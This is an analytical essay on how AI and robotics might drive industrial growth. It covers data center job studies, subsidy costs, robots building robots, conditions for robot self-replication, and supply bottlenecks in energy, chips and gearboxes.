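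### What happens to a county that gets a data center

Most job forecasts that companies and local governments use come from applying input-output tables, like the ones Binder uses, to a single project's spending. As Hicks explains, this method counts every job the project fills as new to the region. It can't show whether the worker would have had another job anyway.

Comparing counties with and without data centers has a different problem, because companies choose places that are already growing. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes work by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright that addresses this by comparing places where companies built data centers with places where companies announced one and then canceled it. Their data cover about 1,500 data centers and 52 canceled projects.

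In the decade after a first large data center opened, employment rose 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. Both industries started small, so the increase at a typical site was only 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and home prices rose 2% to 5%. An earlier version of Bahar and Wright's results showed wages up 3% to 4% and no significant change in home prices, according to AIER's *Plan of Record*, a summer research draft. They revised the results after expanding the sample, so the exact figures may change again.

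Hicks compared the change in employment in Texas counties after a data center arrived with the change in counties that didn't get one. Each data center added about 195 jobs in nonresidential building. He also estimated a gain of 153 jobs in data processing, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. His conclusion that data centers have no net effect on employment is too strong, because an estimate this uncertain is also consistent with a few hundred added jobs. His estimate of 153 is close to what Bahar and Wright found.

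Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng find that a data center raises employment in its host county by about 3.5% and wages by 5% on average, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* In a county with 100,000 jobs, that would be 3,500 more jobs, many times Bahar and Wright's estimate. Only metropolitan counties gained jobs. Elsewhere, data centers often employ fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialized services from outside the county. Bahar and Wright's smaller estimate is more convincing because they use canceled sites for comparison, which are a better guide to what would have happened without the data center.

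Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, take a fourth approach. They predict each county's data center growth from conditions that existed long before, such as its distance from long-distance fiber-optic cables, combined with the growth of data centers abroad. A county's recent boom can't affect these predictions. They find that increasing a county's total data center revenue about 2.7-fold raised employment by 3.9% between 1995 and 2020.

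The estimated effect of data centers on construction jobs was about eight times as large for 1995–2005 as for 1995–2020. The researchers take this as a sign that building jobs come early and then fade. But the two periods include different data centers, so the comparison doesn't follow one group of sites from construction into operation. When the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, the construction effect for 1995–2020 almost disappeared, and the effect on total employment was no longer statistically significant. In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues predict growth differently and still find stronger construction effects over shorter periods. The May version's data stop in 2020, and the typical project before the AI boom was probably much smaller.

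Wu and Liu's study of Maricopa County gives the clearest evidence on a very large project. It compares the county with a "synthetic" Maricopa, a weighted average of other counties whose employment had followed a similar path before TSMC broke ground. Employment in nonresidential building averaged 33% higher than in the synthetic county, and employment among contractors who install wiring, plumbing and cooling was 13% higher. Suppliers added about 7,100 jobs, more than 80% of them in wholesale trade and technical services, because most of the specialized suppliers still make their products elsewhere.

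Employment in chip manufacturing itself did not rise, because Intel's company-wide job cuts roughly offset TSMC's hiring. Chipmaking also employs few people relative to its capital spending, which is about $100,000 per employee each year, compared with $16,000 in manufacturing as a whole. The boom in the first four and a half years was almost entirely in construction and supply. Manufacturing jobs should increase as more fabs open, since only two of the six planned had begun production by the end of 2025.

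### What the public pays for each job

The federal government committed $14.5 billion in grants and about $11.2 billion in tax credits to the Arizona fabs. Wu and Liu divide these amounts by the 26,500 construction and supplier jobs that existed in 2025 and get about $550,000 per job for the grants alone, or nearly $1 million with the tax credits. Earlier studies of public spending found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job.

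Those figures depend on when Wu and Liu count the jobs. From 2021 to 2025, the projects provided an average of 16,800 jobs, or about 80,000 job-years. The grants therefore cost about $180,000 per job-year, and the whole subsidy about $320,000. The cost per job-year will fall further as the fabs keep operating. The subsidies were meant mainly to secure the country's supply of chips rather than to create jobs.

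Subsidies for data centers are harder to defend as job programs. Virginia's sales-tax exemption cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The campaign group Good Jobs First estimated Illinois's subsidy at about $1.4 million per data center job, according to AIER's draft. The draft also cites work by the economist Timothy Bartik suggesting that incentives change only about 12% of companies' location decisions. If that holds for data centers, Illinois paid nearly $12 million for each job it would not otherwise have had.

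Tax breaks probably matter least for the largest projects. Brookings reports that state incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that companies such as Google and Amazon build for themselves. These companies care more about power, land and fiber. In counties with data centers that rent out space, incentives equal 62% of construction investment, and these data centers create the fewest jobs.

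### Why building jobs depend on growth

Operating jobs depend on how much capacity exists. Building jobs depend on how much capacity companies build in a given year, including replacements for old facilities:

building jobs = *b* × capacity built this year

operating jobs = *o* × total capacity

Here *b* is the number of job-years it takes to build a gigawatt, and *o* is the number of people needed to run one. Suppose *b* is 10,000 and *o* is 1,000, a ratio close to those at the sites above. A country starts with 20 gigawatts of data centers, builds more each year until the total levels off, and then only replaces what wears out. For simplicity, assume nothing needs replacing until growth stops, and a twentieth of the total needs replacing each year after that.

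| Year | Gigawatts built | Total gigawatts | Building jobs | Operating jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 35 | 100,000 | 35,000 | 135,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 55 | 200,000 | 55,000 | 255,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 75 | 200,000 | 75,000 | 275,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 95 | 200,000 | 95,000 | 295,000 |
| 6 | 5 | 100 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 7 onward | 5 (replacement) | 100 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |

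Between years 3 and 5, total capacity grows by nearly three-quarters without adding construction jobs. In year 6 the country has more data centers than ever, but three-quarters of the builders have lost their jobs. With these numbers, construction jobs outnumber operating jobs only while companies build more than a tenth of total capacity each year.

The same arithmetic applies to power plants and factories. If capacity doubled every year, as in the fast-growth forecasts, construction jobs would have to double every year too, unless each gigawatt took less labor or robots did the building. Hicks suggests that installation may already have become less labor-intensive, since he found larger employment effects in the Texas counties that got data centers early than in those that got them later. However, he had fewer years of data for the later counties.

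Construction jobs can therefore disappear without a collapse in AI. The number of jobs stops growing if companies build the same amount each year, and it falls if they build less. Maleyev (2026), an economist at KPMG, thinks the greater risk to data center construction comes from 2028 onward, because of long waits for grid connections, rising energy costs and local opposition.

Some electricians are asking whether the end of the data center boom will leave too many skilled workers competing for too few jobs, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Skilled labor demand spikes in wake of AI data center boom*. Unions prefer four-year apprenticeships to Meta's four-week course because apprentices learn a wider range of skills. An apprentice who starts now will finish around the end of 2030 and may need those skills to find work outside data center construction.

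## How much of robot production robots do today

How long people keep the building jobs depends partly on how soon robots can do the work. Robot factories are a good place to look for early signs of this, because their owners know what their machines can do and gain a lot by using them. Several companies now advertise factories where robots build robots, but so far these are all cases of assisted production.

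### Who does what on the line

UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker, opened a plant in the southern city of Liuzhou on September 12, 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the humanoids there work with human operators, mostly stacking and unstacking pallets, loading goods and carrying materials.

Other machines do more of the assembly. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) lists collaborative arms (robot arms that can work safely beside people), power-assisted manipulators, driverless carts and workbenches that rotate 360 degrees. A power-assisted manipulator normally takes the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into place, so people probably still do some of the assembly. Software that UBTech developed with Siemens schedules orders, directs materials and monitors quality, so machines have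 taken over some of the planning too.

The plant handles sub-assembly, final assembly, testing and storage in 14,000 square meters, about the area of two soccer fields. None of those steps makes motors, bearings or chips, which presumably arrive finished. That puts the plant at the first stage of the sequence NASA's lunar team proposed, in which robots assemble robots from parts made elsewhere.

XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, makes the bolder claim that machines do more than 80% of the core processes on its humanoid robot line, but it doesn't identify the ones that people do. The line started on September 8, and Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) publicized it in October. At the launch, XPeng's IRON humanoid came through automated final assembly and walked off the line by itself, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid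 robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).

That percentage counts processes, not hours of work. Suppose a line has ten core processes. Machines do eight that would each take a person five minutes, and people do the other two, such as routing cables and fitting hands, which each take an hour. The line is then 80% automated by XPeng's measure, but machines have taken over only a quarter of the work. If the line finished a robot every two and a half minutes, it would need 48 people working at once. The share of work done by machines at XPeng could be much higher than in this example, but we can't calculate it from the 80% figure.

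XPeng also developed the robot's body, control software and underlying systems itself, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026), but that doesn't mean it makes every part. Each IRON, for example, carries three AI chips, which have to come from a chip factory.

The division of labor between robots and people is clearest at Agile Robots, a German company. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* that robots assemble other robots at its factory near Munich, but people still build the hands and do the final assembly. Ciupek (2026), in *GTC in Berlin*, also reports that people assemble the humanoids. The company is hiring more people to assemble and test mechanical and electronic components for robots, according to its job advertisement, *Produktionsmitarbeiter*. At least one vital part, the computer in Agile's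 new small humanoid, comes from Nvidia.

Agile's humanoid line automates less of final assembly than Fanuc's arm factory did in 1998, when a two-armed robot assembled arms from finished parts. Fanuc's 1981 plant had still needed people for some shifts. Humanoids are harder to assemble than arms, though. A typical industrial arm has six joints, while XPeng's IRON has 76 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), 42 of them in its hands. Agile leaves the hands to people.

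Most of the new humanoids won't make robots, either. XPeng's first ones will greet customers, describe cars, guide visitors and carry out inspections in its own stores and industrial parks. Agile intends its small humanoid for universities and corporate laboratories. UBTech uses some of its own robots in Liuzhou, but production compounds only if large numbers of robots go back into the production chain and do work that would otherwise limit its output. Moving pallets is unlikely to limit output at the Liuzhou plant, since it also has driverless forklifts.

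### Capacity, output and sales

UBTech's plant can finish a humanoid every ten minutes and make 10,000 a year, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). At one every ten minutes, a plant that never stopped would make 52,560 a year, and making 10,000 would take only about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for 208 days. A plant that needed no people would have little reason to close at night, so the lower figure suggests that the plant's hours depend on workers' schedules or expected orders. The ten-minute pace could also be a peak that the plant can't sustain.

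At full pace, the plant would finish a robot every ten minutes, but each robot spends more than four hours in testing alone, so at least 24 would be in testing at once. The plant's automated store holds 112 robots and would fill up in less than 19 hours at that rate.

Sales are much lower than capacity. Gasgoo reports that UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened, but only 921 were full-size. The new plant could make that many in about 154 hours. If full-size sales continued at that rate, a year's orders would use less than a fifth of the plant's capacity. But UBTech sold only about 45 full-size robots in the first half of 2025. Another year of twentyfold growth would take sales well past 10,000, so the plant may not have spare capacity for long.

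The same accounts show 590 million yuan in revenue from full-size humanoids, which implies a rough price of about 640,000 yuan (roughly $90,000) each. That is close to the $100,000 that Davidson and Hadshar use in their payback calculation and three times the $30,000 that Binder assumes for a robot body.

The figures for XPeng and Agile are still mostly plans. In September, XPeng aimed to start mass production by the end of 2026. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November it was aiming for January 2027, on a line meant to finish a robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity. At that pace, the line would make about 40,000 robots a year if it ran the same 1,670 hours as UBTech's plant, or 210,000 if it ran around the clock. Agile expects to make up to 2,000 of its small humanoids in 2027, according to Reuters' *Germany’s Agile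 to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026). Its Agile One humanoid was already in series production by November, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbewertung* reports.

### How many robots there are

Humanoids are a tiny part of the world's robots. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, mostly arms. Factories installed 542,000 that year. The stock grew by 9%, or roughly 385,000, so the other 157,000 or so replaced old machines. At 9% a year, the stock would double in eight years, compared with the six years Davidson and Hadshar calculated for its last doubling.

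Factories in China made 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, 28.5% more than in the same months of 2025, according to national statistics that 曹 cites. That is more than the federation counted for the whole world in all of 2024. Growth alone can hardly explain the gap, so the Chinese statistics probably include more kinds of machine. They are better evidence of fast growth in production than of the number of robots.

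There is no proper census of humanoid robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses a rough estimate of 10,000 in 2025, counting only working machines that are reasonably general-purpose. UBTech alone sold more than that in the first half of 2026 if its small models count, and less than a tenth as many if they don't. Either way, the world has far more industrial arms than humanoids, and the arms do much more of its manufacturing.

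### From demonstrations to reliable work

The case for humanoids depends on what they may soon be able to do, and some demonstrations are impressive. Faisal reports that XPeng's IRON walked onto a stage in Guangzhou in November, introduced itself and answered unscripted questions from the audience in Chinese and English without remote control.

Walking and talking are only a small part of factory work. IRON has more than 1,500 touch-sensing points across its body, which should help it handle objects, but a single human hand has far more light-pressure receptors. Answering questions on stage doesn't show whether a robot can make parts or assemble another robot.

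A success rate on a real task is better evidence, but how much useful work a robot does in a year also depends on its speed, how often it breaks down and how much help it needs from people.

How much failures matter depends on the job. If a robot packs one part a minute and succeeds 96% of the time, it fails once every 25 minutes on average. If a person needs a minute to fix each mistake, one attendant could look after up to 25 such robots. But if a robot had to complete 20 assembly steps in a row, each with a 96% chance of success, and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would finish only 44% of the products without a fault. For a product with 1,000 steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time for nine products in ten to come out right.

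Unlike in that second case, factories usually inspect parts along the way and redo bad work. Even so, the arithmetic helps explain why UBTech's humanoids move materials while more specialized equipment handles the assembly. A dropped box delays work by a minute, but a badly seated connector inside a finished robot could take hours to fix.

### When robots would replace themselves

Zaccone and colleagues propose a way to tell when robots could sustain growth in their own numbers. They distinguish *direct* growth, which comes from human-run factories and can happen even if no humanoid works in one, from *replicative* growth, which comes from existing robots helping to produce new ones. Replicative growth can sustain itself only if each robot adds more than one new robot, on average, before it retires.

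If each robot's work adds 0.1 robots a year and robots last five years, each one adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 robots in its lifetime. A thousand robots would leave 500 successors, those would leave 250, and the population would die out unless people kept building more. Such robots could still be useful to a factory.

The full condition allows robots to become more or less productive as their numbers grow:

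*P* = (*r* ÷ *δ*) × *e*^(*Ka*)

Here *r* is the number of robots each robot adds per year, *δ* is the share of robots that retire each year, and *a* is the number of robots in billions. *K*, which measures feedback, is positive if a larger stock makes each robot more productive, perhaps because specialized suppliers appear, and negative if crowding or shortages make each one less productive. Robot-made production grows when *P* is above one and shrinks when *P* is below one. If *K* is zero, *P* is *r* times the average lifetime, as in the example.

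Passing the threshold doesn't make growth fast. Without feedback, the stock grows at a rate of *r* − *δ*, so it is easy to work out what different doubling times would require of robots that last five years on average:

| Robots that each robot adds per year | Robots added in a lifetime | What happens to the stock without human help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Halves every 7 years |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | Stays the same |
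| 0.3 | 1.5 | Doubles every 7 years |
| 0.55 | 2.7 | Doubles every 2 years |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | Doubles about every year |

For robots to double every year, as in Binder's estimate for the whole automated economy, each would have to add about four and a half robots in its lifetime. Near the threshold, durability can decide whether robots sustain their numbers. Robots that each add 0.3 robots a year do so if they last five years but not if they last three. The motor wear that worries Lee would therefore lower *P* as well as raise repair bills.

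Robots that start below the threshold could in principle reach it through positive feedback, but only if there were a very large number of them. If each robot at first adds half a robot in its lifetime and *K* is 0.10, the strongest feedback in the main scenarios, *P* reaches one when there are about 6.9 billion robots. Until then, robots would make too few new ones to replace those that retire, so the stock could grow only if people kept building more.

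Nobody has measured *r*, *δ* or *K* for robots that make robots. Zaccone and colleagues treat all three as assumptions, and they set the robots' own contribution to zero in their baseline forecast. The baseline runs from the estimated 10,000 humanoids in 2025 to a billion in 2050, a figure based on a Morgan Stanley forecast. The timing of growth between those years comes from the bank's forecast for the United States. The model's close fit to these points shows only that it can reproduce a forecast.

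Most of the paper is about when humanoids might outnumber people, not when they could sustain themselves. If the baseline continued, there would be about four billion humanoids and ten billion people in 2100. For humanoids to catch up by 2050, their number would have to grow 73.5% a year for 25 years, doubling every 15 months. Zaccone and colleagues present this as an extreme stress test. In Binder's model, a fully automated economy would grow at about that speed, so the two differ mainly in whether and when full automation arrives.

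The threshold would be hard to apply to a real factory. If 100 humanoids work in a plant that makes 10,000 humanoids a year, dividing the plant's output by the number of humanoids working there gives 100 new robots per robot per year. That is far above the threshold because it counts the work of everyone else in the plant and all of its suppliers as the humanoids' own. If assembly is a tenth of the total work of making a humanoid, and the humanoids do a twentieth of the assembly, their share is equivalent to 50 robots a year, or half a robot each. Over five years that comes to 2.5 robots each, which still appears to pass the threshold.

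But those 100 humanoids couldn't sustain themselves, because they can't do the other 99.5% of the work. Measured by value, a robot adds more than one robot in its lifetime whenever it pays for itself before the end of its life. A robot that packs car parts can do this by earning money that its owner spends on robots from human-run factories. The calculation therefore tests whether a robot is a profitable investment, as a good delivery van can be, rather than whether robots can build more robots.

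*P* therefore means what Zaccone and colleagues intend only if *r* covers production that robots carry out from start to finish. They acknowledge that this requires closing several linked production chains, including mining, energy, components and chips, and that one large coefficient can't substitute for all of them. Their model also counts only humanoids, so it would understate progress if robot arms, driverless trucks and other specialized machines did most of the work.

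## What would limit the first few doublings

Even if robots could do every job in mining, energy, component-making and chipmaking next year, those industries would still be too small for the economy to grow at its maximum rate. In Binder's tables, machinery and metals make up less than 3% of US output today and about 30% in an economy growing at that rate. Restaurants and clothing stores can't make machine tools, so the economy would spend its first automated years expanding machinery and metals production, and would grow much more slowly in those years than it could later.

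### Seeding an automated sector

Binder's simple model of an automated sector inside the ordinary economy comes down to one formula. Let *Y* be the ordinary economy's yearly output, *s* the share of it that investors put into the new sector each year, and *K* the new sector's capital. The sector reinvests everything it makes, which alone would make it grow at a rate *g*. Its capital therefore rises each year by

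*gK* + *sY*

If it starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is (*sY*/*g*) × (*e*^(*gt*) − 1). Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes *v* dollars of capital, this happens when *K* reaches *vY*, which takes

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)

With *g* = 0.6 and *v* = 3, doubling takes about 4.5 years if investors put in 13% of output each year, and about 12.5 years if they put in 0.1%. The share invested, *s*, has a small effect because it is inside the logarithm. The growth rate, *g*, matters more, and halving it to 0.3 lengthens the two times to about 7 and 23 years.

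The 13% is too generous. It is roughly what the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder notes that most reinvestment replaces things that have worn out. If investors diverted all of that spending, the ordinary economy would shrink, but the formula holds its size constant. At 3%, the first doubling would take nearly seven years.

The value of *v* errs the other way, because it describes today's economy, whose capital includes houses and offices. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must make at least $0.60 of goods a year for each dollar of capital, but *v* = 3 implies only $0.33. Using $0.60 cuts the 4.5 years to 3.6.

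A bigger problem is that the formula assumes investment can immediately buy whatever the new sector needs. If the country makes few machine tools, a larger budget mostly raises their price.

### Machinery first, electricity last

Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 industries. A planner decides how hard to run each industry and what to build next. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows, and people must be able to consume at least as much as they do today. According to the turnpike theorem, a result from the growth theory of the 1950s, the best route to almost any distant goal is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired goods near the end, much as drivers on long trips go out of their way to reach a highway.

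Machinery and metals double within months in this model because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries. They are already large, and power plants take a lot of machinery and construction, which the economy is short of. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the whole economy's size, since everything requires energy:

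| Output of utilities | Plants run as they do now | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Each doubling is faster than the one before because the mix of industries improves. At emergency use, the third doubling takes 1.1 years. But the emergency figures require a night shift in every plant from the first day, when very few robots would be available to staff it. Binder acknowledges that the model assumes a mature automated economy from the start.

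The table also leaves out construction lags and any growth in consumption. Adding them, still at emergency use, gives these times:

| Share of output invested | Lag before new capital starts work | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 more |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 more |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 more |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 more |
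| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 more |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 |

Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make machines can't use the extra money any faster.

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Six or seven years fits current building practice better, since a one-year lag corresponds to about two years of construction, which is at the slow end for factories today.

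Binder allows that early lags may be longer than his central figures while robots are still learning to build. He also thinks the economy may have shifted toward making capital goods before full automation arrives, which would shorten the wait. Construction shows little sign of that shift so far, since total US construction spending was falling in June even as data center building rose sharply.

Reusing existing buildings and equipment would save little time. The United States has about $50 trillion of them, much of it in houses, shops and offices that a fast-growing economy wouldn't need. Binder lets the planner tear these down and reuse their parts, but this saves a few months at most, even if an unrealistically large share of the parts can be reused. People are living and working in most of the buildings, and houses are of little use for making steel. Converting car plants would still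 bring the first robots sooner, but robots are a small part of what has to grow.

### Power plants and their queues

The times above assume that new power plants use the same mix of fuels as today's. Solar would be slower to expand. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, power generation in its present form takes about 30 days to replace itself, while solar takes 1.6 years. Solar alone would keep growth below 0.64 a year, and everything else the economy needs lowers that to 0.48, a doubling time of about 17 months.

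Energy is the tightest limit in these calculations, but others are nearly as tight. Even if energy were free, machine tools and steel would limit the fossil-fueled economy's maximum growth rate to about 1.5 a year, up from 1.15.

A country that wants to grow quickly might therefore build gas plants first, and those need turbines. Buyers of turbines and large transformers already face backlogs of several years. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* leaves these backlogs out of its growth rates on the grounds that they reflect the length of the queue, not the time needed to build the equipment. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but if factories make 100 a year and already have orders for 300, a new customer waits three years.

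Binder is right that a queue needn't slow growth forever, but the queue does show that factories lack capacity now. Suppose the grid grows 2% a year and transformers last 40 years. Factories then make enough transformers each year to equal about 4.5% of the existing stock, including replacements. To double the grid in four years, they would have to make about 21% in the first year, nearly five times as many. Doubling it again in the next two years would take about 20 times today's output, so transformer factories would have to expand far faster than the grid.

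The 71-industry model probably makes that expansion look too easy. It groups electrical equipment with household appliances, so a dishwasher factory counts as capacity for making transformers. More detailed accounts would show whether the few plants that make the largest transformers could grow fast enough.

Much of the wait for a grid connection goes to studies and approvals. Binder's fastest estimates assume that general AI eliminates all regulatory and administrative time. AI could do the engineering studies faster, but it couldn't make a utility or a town council agree. Owners could avoid some of the wait by putting solar panels and batteries beside the factory. This would also require less wire, cutting the time Binder's lightweight panels take to generate the energy used to build them from ten days to about four.

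Raw materials wouldn't limit the first doublings of such a system. Supplying 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present energy use, would take about 16 million tons of copper, less than 2% of known reserves. Cesium and iodine would run short at around 100 terawatts, two or three doublings later. Iodine can also come from seawater, and Binder expects that engineers could design panels without cesium. But the panels assumed in these estimates aren't yet in large-scale production, so the estimates are a better guide to later doublings than to the first.

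### The dispute over advanced chips

Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest features. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost about $300 million and weigh 180 tons each. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, estimates that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow by 17% or 18% a year instead of 14%. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

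The engineer's argument rests on several slow physical steps. A chip factory takes two to four years to build. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. The factory then has to raise its *yield*, the share of chips that work. A change at one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, so engineers have to run real wafers, study the failures and try again. Each run can take months, and the whole process has historically taken one to two years. AI could analyze the failures faster, but only after each run finished.

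The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little to advanced chip factories because these already run automatically except for maintenance and repair. The engineer also does not see a shortage of technicians as a lasting limit, since entry-level training can take as little as eight to ten weeks. But Lee worries that restarting the industry without its present workers could take decades. These views are compatible if experienced workers are there to teach the new ones.

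The engineer calls the growth estimate "ultimately a guess", and it now looks low. ASML (2026) has capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines this year, plans 30% more for 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028. Both increases together would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year. If deliveries kept growing by 30% a year, the number of machines in use would eventually grow at the same rate, doubling about every two and a half years. ASML made these plans without the superfast AI in the engineer's scenario.

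Even so, ASML can't keep up with existing demand. It expects its planned supply to fall short in both 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). Customers are eager to place orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML reach more than 200 machines a year within two years, but current plans fall well short of that.

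Binder doubts that chips would hold back the economy, because making them takes only a small share of its capital. He argues that extra spending can make up for long lead times. If a chip factory takes three years to build and the economy needs chip capacity to double every year, capacity must grow eightfold during construction, so builders need factories with seven times today's capacity under way at once. If existing chip factories were 1% of the economy's capital, the unfinished ones would add at most another 7%, which is expensive but possible.

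This reply works better for later doublings than for the first. A chip factory that nobody has started building can't open next year, however much money is available, and ASML couldn't suddenly deliver seven times as many machines. For the first two to four years, the supply of advanced chips would depend mostly on factories already under construction and on how much more existing ones could produce. One of Binder's readers suggested that chips might become the bottleneck only after the fourth doubling. The time it takes to open new factories suggests that the shortage would come earlier and then ease somewhat.

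How much a chip shortage would limit growth depends mainly on how much compute each robot needs. At Binder's central estimates, 20 million robots working around the clock would do the work of 80 million people and need about 615,000 servers. The servers would contain about five million AI chips and cost around $260 billion, including their data centers. That is comparable to the few hundred billion dollars Huang said the world had already spent on the AI buildout. If the robots needed 100 times as much compute, the cost would be $26 trillion, and chips would run out first. Carlsmith's range for the human brain's compute is wide enough to include either case.

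Manufacturers can make many of the chips in motors, sensors and factory controls with older deep ultraviolet machines instead of EUV. ASML has the capacity to build about 130 of the immersion type this year and plans the same 30% increase for 2027. A shortage of the best chips would therefore limit the number of robots that could run capable AI before it limited the number that could move. Binder concedes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that chips and robots might hold growth back more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyze.

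### Gearboxes for humanoids

The scarcest robot part today is much simpler than a chip. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most robot joints need a *reducer*, a precision gearbox that trades speed for force. Epoch AI compared the number of each part in a basic humanoid with the world's yearly output of that part. The figures below show how many humanoids a year that output could support if robot makers bought all of it:

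| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids that Epoch AI estimates factories made in 2025. The real limit is lower, because other industries use these parts too. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would bring the limit below 170,000. But cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful enough that a hundredfold increase in robot production wouldn't strain supply.

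Reducers are part of the *actuators*, the units that move a robot's joints. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Elon Musk told analysts "there is no existing supply chain" for Tesla's Optimus humanoid. Musk's remark and Epoch AI's figures can both be right, because suppliers already make millions of reducers and motors, but few make them to the exact specifications of a new robot.

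Reducers should be easier to scale up than chips because they require only micrometer precision, not clean rooms. Epoch AI thinks reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand for robots suddenly soared, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Its separate estimate, based on past surges in demand, many of them wartime, is 10 to 30 million. American fighter plane output grew by 25% a year before the Second World War mobilization and by 180% a year once it began. But building the synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with massive government funding.

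A new assembly plant also takes time to build, six to nine months in China if money is no object and two years or more in most Western countries. Western firms could instead convert car plants in six to ten months. Epoch AI estimates that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, equivalent to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. It also estimates that this would take 40,000 construction workers, plus 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories.

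That estimate assumes that Agility Robotics' factory in Oregon reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. It now makes at most 500. At its present output per square foot, ten million robots would need about 13 times as much space. UBTech's Liuzhou plant supports the more optimistic figure. Its rated capacity is about 0.07 humanoids per square foot a year, close to the 0.09 that Epoch AI assumes, but this figure also isn't actual output.

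If demand takes off at the end of 2027, Epoch AI expects production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year to be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million to be plausible. At the top of that range, there could be about 20 million humanoids in total by the end of 2031. Binder's model also reaches 20 million robots after about four years. The agreement is encouraging because Epoch AI counted parts and factories, while Binder used national accounts. Epoch AI also assumed that people would do all the work, so production might grow faster after the first few waves if robots could help build factories.

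### Limits that people choose

Governments could slow the first doublings deliberately or by taking a long time to approve new plants. A cap on approvals would slow growth for longer than a delay would. If each permit takes two years to get but officials will approve any number, owners can apply two years ahead, so growth starts late but can then proceed at full speed. If officials approve only ten plants a year, a country that starts with ten takes one year to double the number, two more years to double it again and four more to double it a third time.

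Binder expects regulation to slow the robots but doubts it could stop them. If one US state banned them, companies could build in a neighboring state, and if the United States banned them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation to defect would never go away.

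This argument is weaker for the first few doublings. Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but at first it would depend on a few existing suppliers. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so a government that can block its exports can delay advanced chip production in other countries. Governments are also willing to restrict AI itself, as the United States showed when it briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release.

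A country that refused would also fall behind slowly at first. Binder calculates that a two-year head start gives a fourfold advantage once output doubles every year. But if the first doubling takes four or five years, a country that holds back would be behind by only a factor of two at the end of it. Its government would have time to watch what happened elsewhere, negotiate or change its mind.

Popular support for limits might be strongest in those years. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. People would pay more for new homes and equipment before the robots had made anything cheaper. Local opposition is already one of the risks KPMG's Maleyev sees for data centers.

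## Human work and wages once robots build the infrastructure

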